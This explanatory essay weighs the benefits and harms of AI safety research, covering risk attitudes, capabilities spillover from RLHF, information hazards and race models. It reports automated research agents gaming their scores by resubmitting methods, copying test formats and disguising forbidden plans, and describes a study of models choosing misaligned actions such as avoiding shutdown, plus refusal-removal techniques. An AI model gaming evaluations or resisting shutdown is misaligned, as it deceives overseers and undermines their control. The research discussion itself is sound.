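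Even mild risk aversion produces the result about making a difference. A risk-neutral donor would give up a certain rescue of ten people for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. In one of Duffy's models, a donor who needs at least a 3% chance before making that trade should support none of the existential-risk projects. Many of her inputs are guesses, and the model penalises a project for having no effect as well as for doing harm. The model is therefore better evidence of how much such choices depend on the donor's attitude to risk than of what any real project is worth.

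### Doing harm and allowing it

Someone might refuse to cause harm out of respect for the people who would suffer it, not to keep their own record clean. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) sets out two principles behind this view before attacking it. They are that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.

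They illustrate the principles with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide, but can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop. Allowing five deaths seems less bad than killing one person, and saving five lives doesn't seem to make up for the killing.

These principles also apply to risk. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a pair of enchanted dice that will save a life if the total is below average and kill someone otherwise. Whoever rolls them gets a dollar. On standard non-consequentialist views, nobody should roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't cancel the chance of killing another.

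A simple way to apply this to research is to multiply the harm a project may do by some factor k. The value of the opening example becomes 10 − 7.5k, so a k just over 4/3 is enough to rule the project out. Counting harm twice as heavily as benefit gives a value of −5.

Researchers might still justify the risk to the people who bear it. If a project lowers the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, the people it endangers may also be the people it protects, and each may expect to gain. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this is enough. They adapt a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths on board. Everyone in the town might have a better chance of survival with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. Residents who cared mainly about their chances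 of survival might disagree, so the case does not settle whether an expected gain for everyone can justify a risk to everyone.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen try to show that these principles lead to an absurd conclusion. A person who drives to the shops slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will affect others, including by causing or preventing fatal accidents, and the effects will grow over the generations.

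The driver has no reason to expect these distant effects to be worse than those of staying at home. But if driving causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and harms count double, the result is as bad as 1,000 deaths with no lives saved, which the benefit of getting groceries can't outweigh. By staying at home, the driver would only allow whatever deaths then occurred. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people do, so the principles imply that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen see this as a reason to reject or revise the principles.

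One reply is that effects nobody can foresee are morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If an effect is foreseeable only when its probability is above some fixed threshold, a person could ignore a risk of killing a million people whenever they could ignore an equally probable risk of killing one. This matters for AI research, where the worst outcomes may be improbable but enormous.

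Others reply that people aren't responsible for harm that results from someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a trader who could sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that a competitor will sell them otherwise. They think the trader should refuse, even though the dictator would be the one to order the killings. The forum post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* responds with a narrower account of causation. We may blame the arms trader, but we don't blame every supplier whose goods made some murder possible. Similarly, the writer's mother would not have had the same child without her schoolteacher, but the teacher didn't cause the birth.

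This reply seems the most promising, because it explains why the driver isn't responsible for deaths centuries later while the arms trader shares responsibility for the dictator's victims. But it gives no rule for difficult cases in between, such as a researcher who publishes a method that a company then uses in a dangerous system. The researcher is more closely involved than the schoolteacher and less closely than the arms trader. How easily the researcher could have foreseen the use would presumably matter.

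Another objection is that staying still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws one person onto another's chest, the first will suffocate the second by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not fully confident that their argument requires people to stay still, but they expect that whatever else it might require would be almost as unappealing.

They suggest that non-consequentialists who want to keep the principles aim to improve the very long-term future, such as by reducing the risk of human extinction. The intended benefits might then be as large as the distant harms. But a life with no other aim would be extremely demanding, and the suggestion would not justify every safety project. If harms count double, a project still has to do more than twice as much good as harm in expectation, and the opening example does not.

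### Choosing between a safe and a risky project

Suppose a researcher can choose between the risky project in the opening example and a safe project certain to do 2 units of good. The table gives the value of each project under each view. The last column shows the risky project with a safeguard that cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 2%. The "threatened world" has a 10% chance of being worth 0, and the risky project does good there exactly when it is most needed.

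| View | Safe project | Risky project | Risky project with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Averse to bad outcomes, fixed world | 2 | −13.6 | −4.9 |
| Averse to bad outcomes, threatened world | 2 | 5.4 | 13.5 |
| Averse to risk in one's own contribution | 2 | −13.6 | −4.9 |
| Counts the harm one does double | 2 | −5 | 4 |

A risk-neutral researcher chooses the risky project, but by only half a unit, so a small error in the estimates could reverse the decision. For a researcher who is averse to bad outcomes, the choice depends on when the harm would occur. In the threatened world, they would accept the project even if a 7% chance of harm made it slightly harmful on average, for the same reason that people buy insurance that costs more than it is expected to pay out.

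Researchers who give extra weight to the harm they do choose the safe project before the safeguard is in place and the risky one afterwards. Researchers who are averse to risk in their own contribution choose the safe project in both cases, and with the p² weighting they would do so even if the risky project could do no harm. The arguments of Greaves and colleagues are strongest against this aversion to risk, because people who adopt it in order to help others may fail to provide help that others need.

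All these researchers would welcome the safeguard if they had to give up nothing for it, and all must estimate the harm before they can choose. They disagree about how much good to give up for the safeguard. A researcher who counts harm double would give up twice as much as a risk-neutral one.

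## Safety research that speeds up AI capabilities

Much technical safety research could do harm through capabilities spillover, meaning that it also helps make AI more capable, which leaves people less time to prepare for the dangers of powerful AI. A funder needs to weigh this harm against the good a project would do.

### How safety research reaches capabilities

A safety method can make models more useful. Suppose researchers find a way to stop a chatbot from insulting people and ignoring their instructions. A company that uses it has a better product, which attracts customers and investors. Their money pays for more computing power and staff, so more capable models arrive sooner. This can happen even if the method doesn't improve the model's knowledge or reasoning.

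Safety researchers also study how models work. When they discover a mechanism that lets one type of model do something well, other researchers can add that mechanism to a type of model that lacks it.

Once researchers publish a way to score truthfulness, developers can train models to raise the score. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration (being no more confident than one's record justifies). A developer can raise the score by making a model more accurate, and so more capable, without making it more honest.

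People and tools also move between safety and capabilities work. A safety team that experiments on large models has to write software for training them and learn what to do when training fails. Its employer can use the software for other purposes, and other companies can hire its members.

More capable models aren't always more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, the first stage of training on a large general dataset, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Planning further ahead might help a system avoid irreversible mistakes, but it might also help it pursue a harmful goal. The main argument against safety research that speeds up capabilities is therefore that it leaves less time to prepare.

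### A simple balance

Suppose a project has a probability q of cutting the risk of a catastrophe by R percentage points, but brings dangerous AI forward by T months. If each month of lost preparation adds c percentage points of risk, the project changes the risk by:

cT − qR

A project breaks even when T = qR/c, where T is the number of months it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 points of risk (c), and the project has a 20% chance (q) of cutting the risk by 0.5 points (R). It then breaks even at 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1 month. If it brings dangerous AI forward by only a week, it adds about 0.02 points of risk and removes an expected 0.1, so it is clearly worth doing.

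These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on c. If a month is worth 0.01 points, the project could shorten the time available by ten months before it did net harm, but only by three days if a month is worth a full point. The value of a month depends on what people would do with it. A month in which thousands of researchers can study a nearly dangerous system may be worth far more than a month ten years earlier, when few people were working on the problem.

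T is equally hard to know, because it depends on what other people would have done. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the project brought that method forward by six months and AI as a whole by much less. The other team's version would also have reduced the risk, so the project's benefit is smaller too.

Like the chance of harm, T has to be an average over the possible results. Suppose a project will probably bring dangerous AI forward by three days, but has a 5% chance of setting off a race that brings it forward by two years. The average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 24 = 1.3 months, which is above the break-even point.

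### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI have people rate what a model does, then train it to do what they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human ratings were too expensive for this to work, so they took little interest in the subtler ways it might fail. A working version, he argued, would give them real failures to study and supply the parts for more advanced methods such as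 debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

The project also shows how people and tools move from safety research into capabilities work. Christiano's colleagues had to build software for training large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of the team then began applying the results to OpenAI's products.

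Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. If bringing powerful AI forward by a month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, four days would add about 0.013 points. The work would be worthwhile if it had a 3% chance of cutting the risk by half a point.

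He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. Safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, and most aren't trying to speed it up. Companies could have used imitation learning instead, which trains a model to copy good examples and which he thought worked nearly as well. Slower progress at first might only lead to faster progress later, when people realised what the models could do and spent more on them. And the lost time mattered little, because few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

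The sharpest criticism came from a reader whom Christiano calls Oliver, in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he thought these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system.

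Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought someone would soon have closed that gap even without RLHF. He also thought that if every important event in AI were credited with an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Another comment pointed out that independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent causes, each raising or lowering investment by $10 billion, produce a standard deviation of only √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion.

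The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison of two versions of GPT-3. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, such as the training data.

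Oliver found more support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was so aggressive towards users in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". He believed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, the next best method after RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute, but he was guessing as an outsider.

The two sides disagreed less than it had seemed. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. One estimate in the discussion was that an increase of this size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Oliver thought that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other investment, which would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to three to ten weeks.

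If speeding up AI by a month adds 0.1 points of risk, then one to four weeks add 0.02 to 0.09 points, and three to ten weeks add 0.07 to 0.23. A project that removes 0.1 points is worthwhile at the lower estimate and may be harmful at the higher one. Oliver also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which would raise the average further. But not all of ChatGPT's effects were due to RLHF, and the two sides disagreed mainly about RLHF's share.

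In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) questions how much alignment research reduces risk. He thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the destructive power it would give to whoever has it. A perfectly obedient system doesn't remove that danger, and armies or criminals can adapt the techniques that make a commercial model polite. In his view, RLHF helped make ChatGPT acceptable to users, governments and the media, and so helped start a race without dealing with the main problem. If alignment research addresses only a fifth of the risk its supporters expect, the break-even point in the example falls from a month to six days.

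Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, and he gives no estimate of how much it has sped up AI capabilities. His argument also partly undermines itself. He says companies work on alignment because it helps them sell their products. If so, they would have paid for much of this work anyway, and a researcher who refuses to do it delays AI very little.

RLHF has since become a standard example of spillover. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show why countries such as the US and China might hesitate to share safety research. It now seems hard to deny that RLHF helped companies sell chatbots, so Christiano probably underrated its commercial importance. But we can still only guess how many weeks it saved and what those weeks were worth.

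### Interpretability and the design of models

Interpretability has had less influence on how companies build models, with some exceptions. One is the discovery of induction heads, which look back to an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. In early 2023, researchers confirmed that this discovery had been a core motivation for their work on two papers about improving AI models.

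*Interpretability externalities case study* discusses H3, a neural network design that worried safety researchers at the time. A commenter replied that H3 should hardly change anyone's opinion. Another view in the discussion was that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail to last, because simpler designs with more computing power overtake them. Attention is an exception, as are residual connections, which let information skip over parts of the network. These exceptions matter more than the many failures because today's language models depend on them.

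Attention also shows that studying a mechanism closely can be useful. Researchers noticed that models direct a lot of attention to certain words, known as attention sinks, that carry little information. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits studies of this and related patterns with "numerous fundamental improvements", although many of these studies were informal analyses by people trying to build better models.

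Interpretability can also improve safety training. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a language model's internal numbers controls whether it refuses a request. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents have since combined edits to this direction with ordinary safety training to make a model harder to trick into harmful answers.

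Interpretability research may have done little to speed up capabilities so far only because it is not yet good enough to help anyone much. Someone who understood a language model well enough to write an equally good one by hand could probably also find a more efficient design. If ambitious interpretability research succeeds, its benefits for safety and for capabilities are likely to grow together. A few publications may also account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a team that has published five minor findings without doing harm has learned little about what publishing a breakthrough would do. This is one reason some researchers favour showing the most sensitive findings to a few trusted colleagues before publishing them.

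A citation study gives better evidence of influence than these individual cases. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined more than 185,000 papers connected with two leading conferences on language processing and surveyed 138 people in the field. They looked at papers outside interpretability and analysis that an academic search engine classed as highly influenced by the ten most cited works in that area. More than a third of these papers proposed new methods. Most survey respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis research.

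The influence was weaker on the most important work. Of the 50 most cited papers from outside the area, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper. In the survey, 31% of respondents thought such research was not important for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability themselves gave it less credit for progress than others did, perhaps because they knew of more interpretability papers that nobody used.

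These results don't measure spillover from safety research specifically, because Mosbach and colleagues counted any research that aims at a deeper understanding of language models, whether or not it concerned safety. The two conferences also miss much of the safety work that appears in blog posts, and only one respondent worked in industry without being a researcher. Most importantly, a citation can show that one paper influenced another, but not how much later the second would have appeared without the first, and the balance of benefit and harm depends on that delay.

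### Judging safety work by its gain relative to capabilities

Researchers who don't know the delay can still check whether a method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose testing the method on both its safety goal and ordinary measures of capability, such as accuracy in classifying images, and aiming to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. More cautious researchers can aim for methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

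One example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model saw in training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a researcher who improves detection by building a better classifier has made the model no safer than expected for its accuracy. But other methods improve detection with hardly any change in accuracy.

This is a useful way to find out whether a result is really about safety, but a ratio can be misleading when deciding whether a project is worth doing. Suppose one project cuts risk by 0.5 points and brings dangerous AI forward by a month, while another cuts risk by 0.05 points and brings it forward by a day and a half. The smaller project has twice the ratio. But if each month adds 0.1 points of risk, the larger project reduces risk by 0.4 points overall and the smaller by only 0.045.

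Capability tests can also miss the way a method speeds up AI by attracting investment. A method that makes a chatbot more pleasant may bring in billions of dollars without changing its scores in mathematics or image classification. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise that RLHF can have this kind of effect when it trains models on the tasks users want done, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest modelling more lasting human values instead. But to detect the effect in general, researchers would have to ask who would pay for a method, as well as run the usual tests.

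Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues say in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures might work only with advanced systems, or might require researchers to develop capabilities along the way. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that plenty of other people are working on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use what those people produce. That is good advice when others are already developing the capability. When nobody else is, waiting could delay the safety research for years, but that is also when developing the capability would speed up AI the most.

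### Automated safety research

AI systems that carry out research could change the pace of both safety and capabilities work. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues described a system of automated alignment researchers at Anthropic, built with the model Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it the task of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and making up facts.

Four AI agents begin each attempt by surveying the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposes a method, describes it in a short paper, trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receives a score. It then shares the result with the others and starts again. The score combines three to five safety tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent can't succeed by doing well on just one. A separate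 program rejects any method that makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

On a further test that the agents never see, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues also chose a method for each kind to try on other models, and these methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Behaviour improved in almost every case in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour.

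For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for the same tests. Together they covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each costs about $130, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit their ideas without trying them out, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky.

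In a smaller study, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas Tülu 3, a published training programme, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers. The comparison covers only the ten kinds of misbehaviour targeted in the study.

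A tool like this suits any goal that a computer can score, not just safety, because its agents propose a method, measure the result and keep what works. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so someone who wanted more capable models would mainly have to replace the safety tests with tests of programming or mathematics. The check on capabilities wouldn't detect spillover, because it only rejects methods that make a model less capable. Still, large AI companies have strong reasons to build such systems themselves, so the published code may not speed them up much.

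Automating research helps safety if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away at the present pace. If automation doubles the pace of capabilities research and triples the pace of safety research, researchers have 12 months, in which they can do as much safety work as they would have done in 36 months at the old pace. If it instead triples the pace of capabilities research and doubles the pace of safety research, they have 8 months and can do 16 months' worth. In both cases, governments have much less time to pass laws and set up inspections, and automated research can't do that for them.

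The second case may be more likely. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has been working for days, and there may be no test for new kinds of misbehaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that much alignment research produces results that people find hard to check, so automated researchers may make serious mistakes that nobody notices.

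Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A capabilities team has some protection against this kind of cheating because customers soon notice if a model can't do what its scores suggest, but hidden misbehaviour may not be discovered until it causes harm.

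### When only cautious laboratories adopt safety methods

Safety research might also do harm by slowing down only the cautious laboratories. When researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, cautious laboratories lose time adopting it, while reckless ones carry on without it. The reckless laboratories then attract more investment and use their better models to do research faster, so their lead grows. On this view, good safety research without regulation makes it more likely that a reckless laboratory will build the most powerful systems.

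Reckless companies will adopt a safety method like RLHF without any pressure because it improves the product, so it speeds up the whole industry but doesn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A safeguard that costs more than it earns doesn't speed up the industry, but it does put cautious companies at a disadvantage, because reckless ones won't adopt it unless they are pressured to. A safeguard that costs little and earns little largely avoids both problems.

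The size of the disadvantage also matters. A laboratory that spends 5% of its time on extra checks falls about 18 days behind in a year. That gap might make little difference if competitors can all copy one another's ideas, but it could be decisive if the leader's models can speed up their own development.

A safeguard can lower the overall risk even if reckless laboratories take the lead more often. Suppose a cautious and a reckless laboratory are equally likely to lead. The risk of catastrophe is 8% if the cautious one leads and 12% if the reckless one does, so the average risk is 10%. A new safeguard would cut either laboratory's risk by 2 percentage points, but only the cautious one adopts it, so the risks become 6% and 12%. The average risk then falls as long as the cautious laboratory keeps more than a one-in-three chance of leading. If its chance drops from 50% to 40%, the average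 risk is 9.6%. If it drops to 20%, the average risk is 10.8%, higher than without the safeguard.

If a law made both laboratories use the safeguard, their chances would stay equal and the average risk would fall to 8%. Uneven adoption is therefore a good argument for regulation but a weaker one against research, because a law can only require safeguards that somebody has invented. It is also a reason to make safeguards cheaper, since Hendrycks and Mazeika note that developers are more likely to include safety features that cost them less. If methods that need as little data as the 2,400 training examples in Chen and colleagues' study prove reliable, laboratories would lose less by using them, so even reckless ones would have less reason to refuse.

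## Harm from published findings and from the experiments themselves

A safety project can also do harm without bringing powerful AI any closer. Its findings may help someone carry out an attack, or its experiments may go wrong and hurt people who had no part in them. In 2026, tests of AI models led to break-ins at several real companies.

### Dangerous findings

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, which can be enough for people who can work out the details themselves.

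Safety researchers produce both data and ideas that others can misuse. A team that tests a chatbot's safeguards may compile a list of prompts that get past them, and anyone who obtains the list can use it. An example of a idea that can be misused is Arditi and colleagues' discovery of the direction that controls a model's refusals. Safety researchers have found it useful, but someone with a copy of a model can also use it to remove the refusals.

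Showing that something can be done is sometimes enough to cause harm, even if the method stays secret. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb, since a country that knows a bomb is possible has more reason to try to build one. Suppose a new type of attack would cost a criminal group 10 units to develop and bring in 50 units if it worked. If the group thinks the attack has a 10% chance of working, its expected gain is only 5 units, so it doesn't try. If a safety team then demonstrates the attack and the group raises its estimate to 60%, the expected gain rises to 30 units and the attempt becomes worthwhile.

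Drawing attention to information that is already public can do further harm. Attackers have many options and don't know which will work, so a careful study of society's worst weaknesses could save them a long search. But clumsy attempts at secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

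AI companies face this choice with findings about their own research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that, since October 2025, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

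Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Because both reasons apply to the same details, outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy serves safety. Even with the redactions, competitors now know from the published result that AI can greatly speed up AI development, which may encourage them to find out how.

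### Why publication can't be undone

A team that withholds a finding can still publish it next year, but retracting a published paper doesn't make its readers forget the idea.

Suppose publishing a finding will do either 10 units of good or 12 units of harm. The team could publish now, or spend a year finding out which is true and publish only if the finding is safe. The delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth, to 8 units. If the chance of harm is 30%, publishing now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4 units, while waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. If the chance of harm is 5%, publishing now is worth 8.9 units and waiting is worth 7.6. Waiting is better when the chance of harm is above one in seven.

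Waiting is worth less if the year teaches the team little, or if another team publishes the same finding in the meantime.

### Attackers and defenders

A publication can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more. It covers only misuse and leaves aside the wider benefits of open science, which might still justify publishing a finding that helps attackers more than defenders.

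Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are between these two groups, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that of 100 potential attackers, 10 could make a discovery themselves, 30 could use it after reading a paper, and 60 couldn't use it even then. Publishing the paper gives 30 more people the means to attack. If the researchers also release a simple program that 40 of the remaining 60 can run, 70 more people have the means. Leaving out the program would prevent more than half of that increase, at least until somebody else wrote one.

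Besides the information, defenders need a defence that works and a way to get people to adopt it. When a researcher finds a flaw in software, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. So publishing the flaw tends to favour defenders, provided the maker has had time to prepare.

In other fields a repair may be expensive or impossible. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in lock systems in which one master key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks one building at a time. Some viruses have no vaccine, and a design for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

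After OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, many of the arguments for openness came from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments are weaker for AI, because harmful uses of AI often exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and a software update can't change that.

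Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and the software would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also learn to evade a detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications help attackers more than defenders.

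The same safety finding might do more good than harm for one model and the reverse for another. A way to get past a chatbot's safeguards resembles a software flaw if the chatbot runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. But if people have downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies.

Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the defence, which researchers sometimes give, that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Their rule is a good one when several teams are reasoning the same way, because each could otherwise justify publishing by saying that the others will. But if another team is certain to publish next month, withholding the finding delays the harm by only a month. To judge the effects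 of a decision, a researcher has to estimate how much it will influence other teams.

### When rivals learn how far ahead they are

A publication can also reveal how much progress its authors have made. Competitors who learn that a rival is close may neglect safety to win, while those who had overestimated the rival may feel less pressure to do so. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a mathematical model to find out when each effect is stronger.

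In the model, actors race to develop a technology that gives the winner a large advantage. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners on safety, but this raises the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. The abstract *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes three versions of the race, in which capabilities are unknown, known only privately, or known to everyone. Each version has a set of strategies that no actor would want to depart from, given what it knows and what the others are doing.

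The results depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. At zero decisiveness, every actor has the same chance however hard it tries. A formula that economists often use for contests illustrates what happens as decisiveness rises. If two actors have capabilities x and y, and d is the decisiveness, the first wins with probability:

xᵈ / (xᵈ + yᵈ)

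Suppose the actors are evenly matched, and one can gain a 10% lead by cutting corners. This lead would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4% if d is 1, and to 72% if d is 10. Suppose also that winning is worth 100 units, and that cutting corners adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which the actor would lose 100 units. The added risk is an expected loss of 5 units. The expected gain is 2.4 units when d is 1 and 22 units when d is 10, so the actor would cut corners only when d is 10.

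Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when a race's decisiveness is low, nobody takes risks, whatever they know about each other. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous, because actors may believe the race is close when it isn't. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, because actors who discover that they are nearly level cut corners to gain a small advantage.

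A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge. It assumed that the more capable actor always wins and that only the winner's choices affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions. When the loser's choices matter too, weaker actors have a reason to be more careful, but every actor also benefits less from its own caution. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches similar conclusions about states competing to develop a dangerous military technology.

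The model uses no data from real races, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on it. But it is useful for showing that people who disagree about openness should be arguing about how decisive the race is. If AI companies can quickly copy one another's advances, a small lead matters little, and openness about progress should reduce risk. If AI that does research allows the leader to pull away, the race may be decisive enough that the same openness increases risk.

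The model also covers only knowledge of how capable rivals are, not knowledge that would make them more capable. Anthropic let METR publish the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is information about its position in the race. It redacted evidence about what was driving that pace, which could have helped competitors catch up. Many research papers contain both kinds of knowledge, so publishing one might both make rivals less afraid of each other and speed them up.

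### Teaching models to misbehave

Published safety research can also affect the AI models trained on it. Much of the text used in pretraining language models comes from the internet, and it includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, in science fiction as well as in safety papers. When a developer later asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may imitate the AI systems described in that text.

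Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with stories about evil machines and most text about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced important choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

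The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding being shut down. About two thirds of the questions had artificial documents about similar situations. The others came from textbooks and had no such documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

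| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the model worse, since removing it lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But this is weak evidence against safety research in particular, because the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and safety papers can only have been a small part of that.

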